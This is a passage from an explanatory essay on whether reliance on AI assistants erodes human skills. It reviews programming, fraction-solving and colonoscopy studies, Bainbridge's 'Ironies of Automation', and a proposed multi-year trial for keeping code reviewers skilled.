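| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
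| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI, while the twelve in the first three rows averaged 33%. The higher-scoring group took about 23 minutes and the lower-scoring group about 24. Only the four people who handed all the work to the AI saved much time. They finished 2.5 minutes sooner than the people who asked only about concepts, but scored 26 percentage points lower.

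The evidence for collaboration over delegation is much weaker than the evidence from comparing people with and without AI. The study assigned the assistant at random, so the two groups were probably similar to begin with, but participants chose how to use it. A curious or capable programmer is more likely to ask how a library works, and might have scored well with any tool. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may have done so because they were already lost.

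The groups are also tiny, and Shen and Tamkin labeled the patterns high-scoring or low-scoring after seeing the quiz results, so the two sets were bound to differ in average score. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish cause. A better test would randomly assign people either an assistant that only explains or one that only writes code.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, ran a similar study with 54 computing students who built a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users built a better game in less time, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, the two groups did about equally well, though the agent's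 users had better code to start from.

This study assigned the tool at random, so the students' own habits can't explain the difference in understanding. It gives less support to the idea that asking for explanations is enough. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the questions, about the same as those who only pasted in the assignment (65%).

### Giving up sooner

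*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 Americans. People in the AI group practised with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answer to each problem, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. They could skip any problem, which the researchers treated as giving up. The whole session took about 15 minutes, and pay didn't depend on right answers.

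| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI / never had AI | Skipped, after AI / never had AI | Effect on solving (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 |

The effect size d is in the same units as g in the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. The first experiment probably overstates the effect, because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and people in the AI group could pass that test with the assistant's answers. Weak participants were therefore removed from the other group but stayed in the AI group. The improved version instead excluded people based on a pretest they took without help. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to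 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

In the improved version, the 61% of the AI group who said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who never used it solved 89%. The people who never used it did 12 points better than the control group, although neither group had any help from AI. They were therefore probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start, even though the groups had similar scores on three easy pretest problems. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints, so these results don't show that hints are harmless and answers harmful.

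The AI group probably missed some practice and became less willing to make an effort, since fifteen minutes with an assistant can hardly make an adult forget how to do fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take. Some participants may also have been annoyed at losing the tool, and flat pay gave them no financial reason to keep trying. Nobody retested them the next day to see whether the effect lasted.

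*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) did test people later, and found the opposite result. In the study, 211 undergraduates read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and wrote an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards than those without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead. The students allowed to use AI had spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching.

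The instructions may explain much of why the results differed from those of the Trio experiment. Contractor and Reyes told students that their task was to learn and that their pay depended on how they did, while Shen and Tamkin told the programmers in the Trio experiment to hurry. The students also learned facts and concepts, which a good explanation can convey, whereas people learn to find errors largely by making them. A company that judges its junior developers by speed creates conditions closer to those of the Trio experiment.

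### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

Experts may lose skills they no longer use. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors at four Polish centres who regularly used such a system performed without it.

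In the three months before AI became available, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

As in any before-and-after comparison, something other than the AI could have caused the change. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists general trends, the season and a different mix of patients as possible causes. According to *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling, the centres randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI. If so, doctors weren't simply saving the AI for patients likely to have adenomas. But random assignment within the second period doesn't make its patients comparable with those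 of the first. There was also no group of doctors who never got the AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues later followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

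| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from before to after in either group. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year Japanese study in which detection without AI did not decline.

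The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary, which would help a hospital that stops using AI permanently more than one whose system fails suddenly.

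### The operator who only watches

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why such a loss would matter, writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates everything possible, leaving the operator to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. But to take over, the operator needs practice at running the process, which the automation has taken away. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. In plants run by hand, operators sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it.

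Watching the computer work is difficult too. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Having them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging those decisions.

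Suppose the reviewer at the online shop wrote code for ten years, then spent the next two only approving what agents write. One night the shop starts paying refunds twice, and the agent's fix makes the problem worse. She now has to find the fault in code she has read but never worked on, and she hasn't debugged anything herself for two years.

Reading every change keeps her familiar with the code, but perhaps not familiar enough. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who approved the agent's edits one file at a time understood their code better (78%) than those who let edits through automatically (62%). They also knew more about programming beforehand, but they still understood their code less well than the average student who had used the chatbot.

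Diagnosis seems to be the skill most at risk. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises research on pilots who used automation. Their manual flying remained good, but they got worse at working out what had failed and what to do next. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes beginners who had to repair a fault planted in their own working program. Those who had used AI freely kept examining the buttons on the screen, although the fault was in the code that fetched the data.

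Bainbridge's argument applies less strongly to the shop than to an aeroplane, because the shop can switch off refunds and restore yesterday's version. She recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Reviewers also see far more faults than the operators she described. Reviewers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied sent back about a quarter of pull requests, which keeps them alert. But as agents improve, reviewers will find fewer faults and get less practice, and the remaining faults will probably be harder to spot. Bainbridge expected this and warned that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

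One of her remedies is to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. The reviewer could similarly spend two hours a week, or 5% of her working time, writing a small change herself or tracing a planted fault.

### When a lost skill matters

People have dropped many skills without harm. Hardly any programmers can still write machine code, because compilers produce it so reliably that almost nobody checks their output. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls the evidence for deskilling by AI contested, and notes that pooled results from earlier technologies mostly count against deskilling.

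A lost skill matters only if someone still needs it to check the work, handle exceptions or train successors. In matching decompilation, a byte-by-byte comparison checks the agent's code, so nobody has to be able to match a function by hand to check it. But the person reviewing the refund code uses much of the same knowledge to judge it as she would to write it. If agents become as reliable as compilers, she can safely forget that knowledge.

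The same reasoning applies to colonoscopy. One British reaction collected by the Science Media Centre mentions the possible reply "who cares if more cancer is identified". Suppose doctors find adenomas in 6 more of every 100 patients when AI is on, but relying on it makes them find adenomas in 6 fewer when it is off. A clinic then finds adenomas in more patients overall if it uses AI in more than half of its examinations. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI, so doctors like them would have no gain to offset a loss. AI may also help doctors find more adenomas without preventing more cancer. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that these systems reduce cancer cases or deaths.

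AI can also teach the skill it might replace. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. Six doctors are too few to settle the question, but the result is consistent with the gains made by Contractor and Reyes's students. Beginners may benefit from seeing what an expert would notice if they also have to look for themselves.

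### Where the next reviewers come from

The worry that firms will run out of people who can judge the work is old. Bainbridge reported that former manual operators were supervising the plants of her time, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats keeping people skilled as an investment. Involving someone who is worse than the AI lowers output today but builds a skill the firm may need when the AI fails. Suppose a junior developer who costs $50 an hour writes code by hand one day a week. Over 48 weeks, the firm pays about $19,000 for code that an agent could write for much less. If she leaves after two years, another firm benefits from her training. Each firm therefore has a reason to let others do the training, even if all of them will need experienced reviewers.

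Firms will also find it harder to tell who has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and points out that two people can produce the same work with AI while acquiring very different skills. Signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower progress among most users, but not among those linked to the teams of two major programming contests. Stronger programmers may use AI to practise more effectively, or they might improve however they practised. In either case, firms should test people without AI before promoting them to reviewer.

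### What a study over several years could settle

The existing evidence leaves a gap that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes well. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people without showing what they learn. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the quantity that a long study would need to estimate:

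skilling effect = unassisted performance after a period with AI − unassisted performance after the same period without AI

A negative value means people lost skill or failed to gain it. Neither colonoscopy study measured the second term, because both compared doctors with their earlier selves.

Several firms could jointly run a three-year trial that randomly assigns a few hundred new developers to three ways of working. One group would delegate freely. Another would use agents that explain their work and ask for corrections. The third would work without AI one day a week. Every six months, all the developers would look for planted bugs in unfamiliar code, once without AI and once with their usual tools.

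The test with their usual tools matters more to the firm. If the free delegators do worse only when working alone, they have lost a skill they rarely need. The firm should pay for practice if they also catch fewer faults with their tools and the gap grows each year. Retesting some of the weaker developers after a month of work by hand would show how quickly the skill comes back.

The tests would need supervision. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and METR lost participants who refused to give it up. Agents will change a great deal in three years, but all three groups would get the new ones, so the comparison would still be fair.
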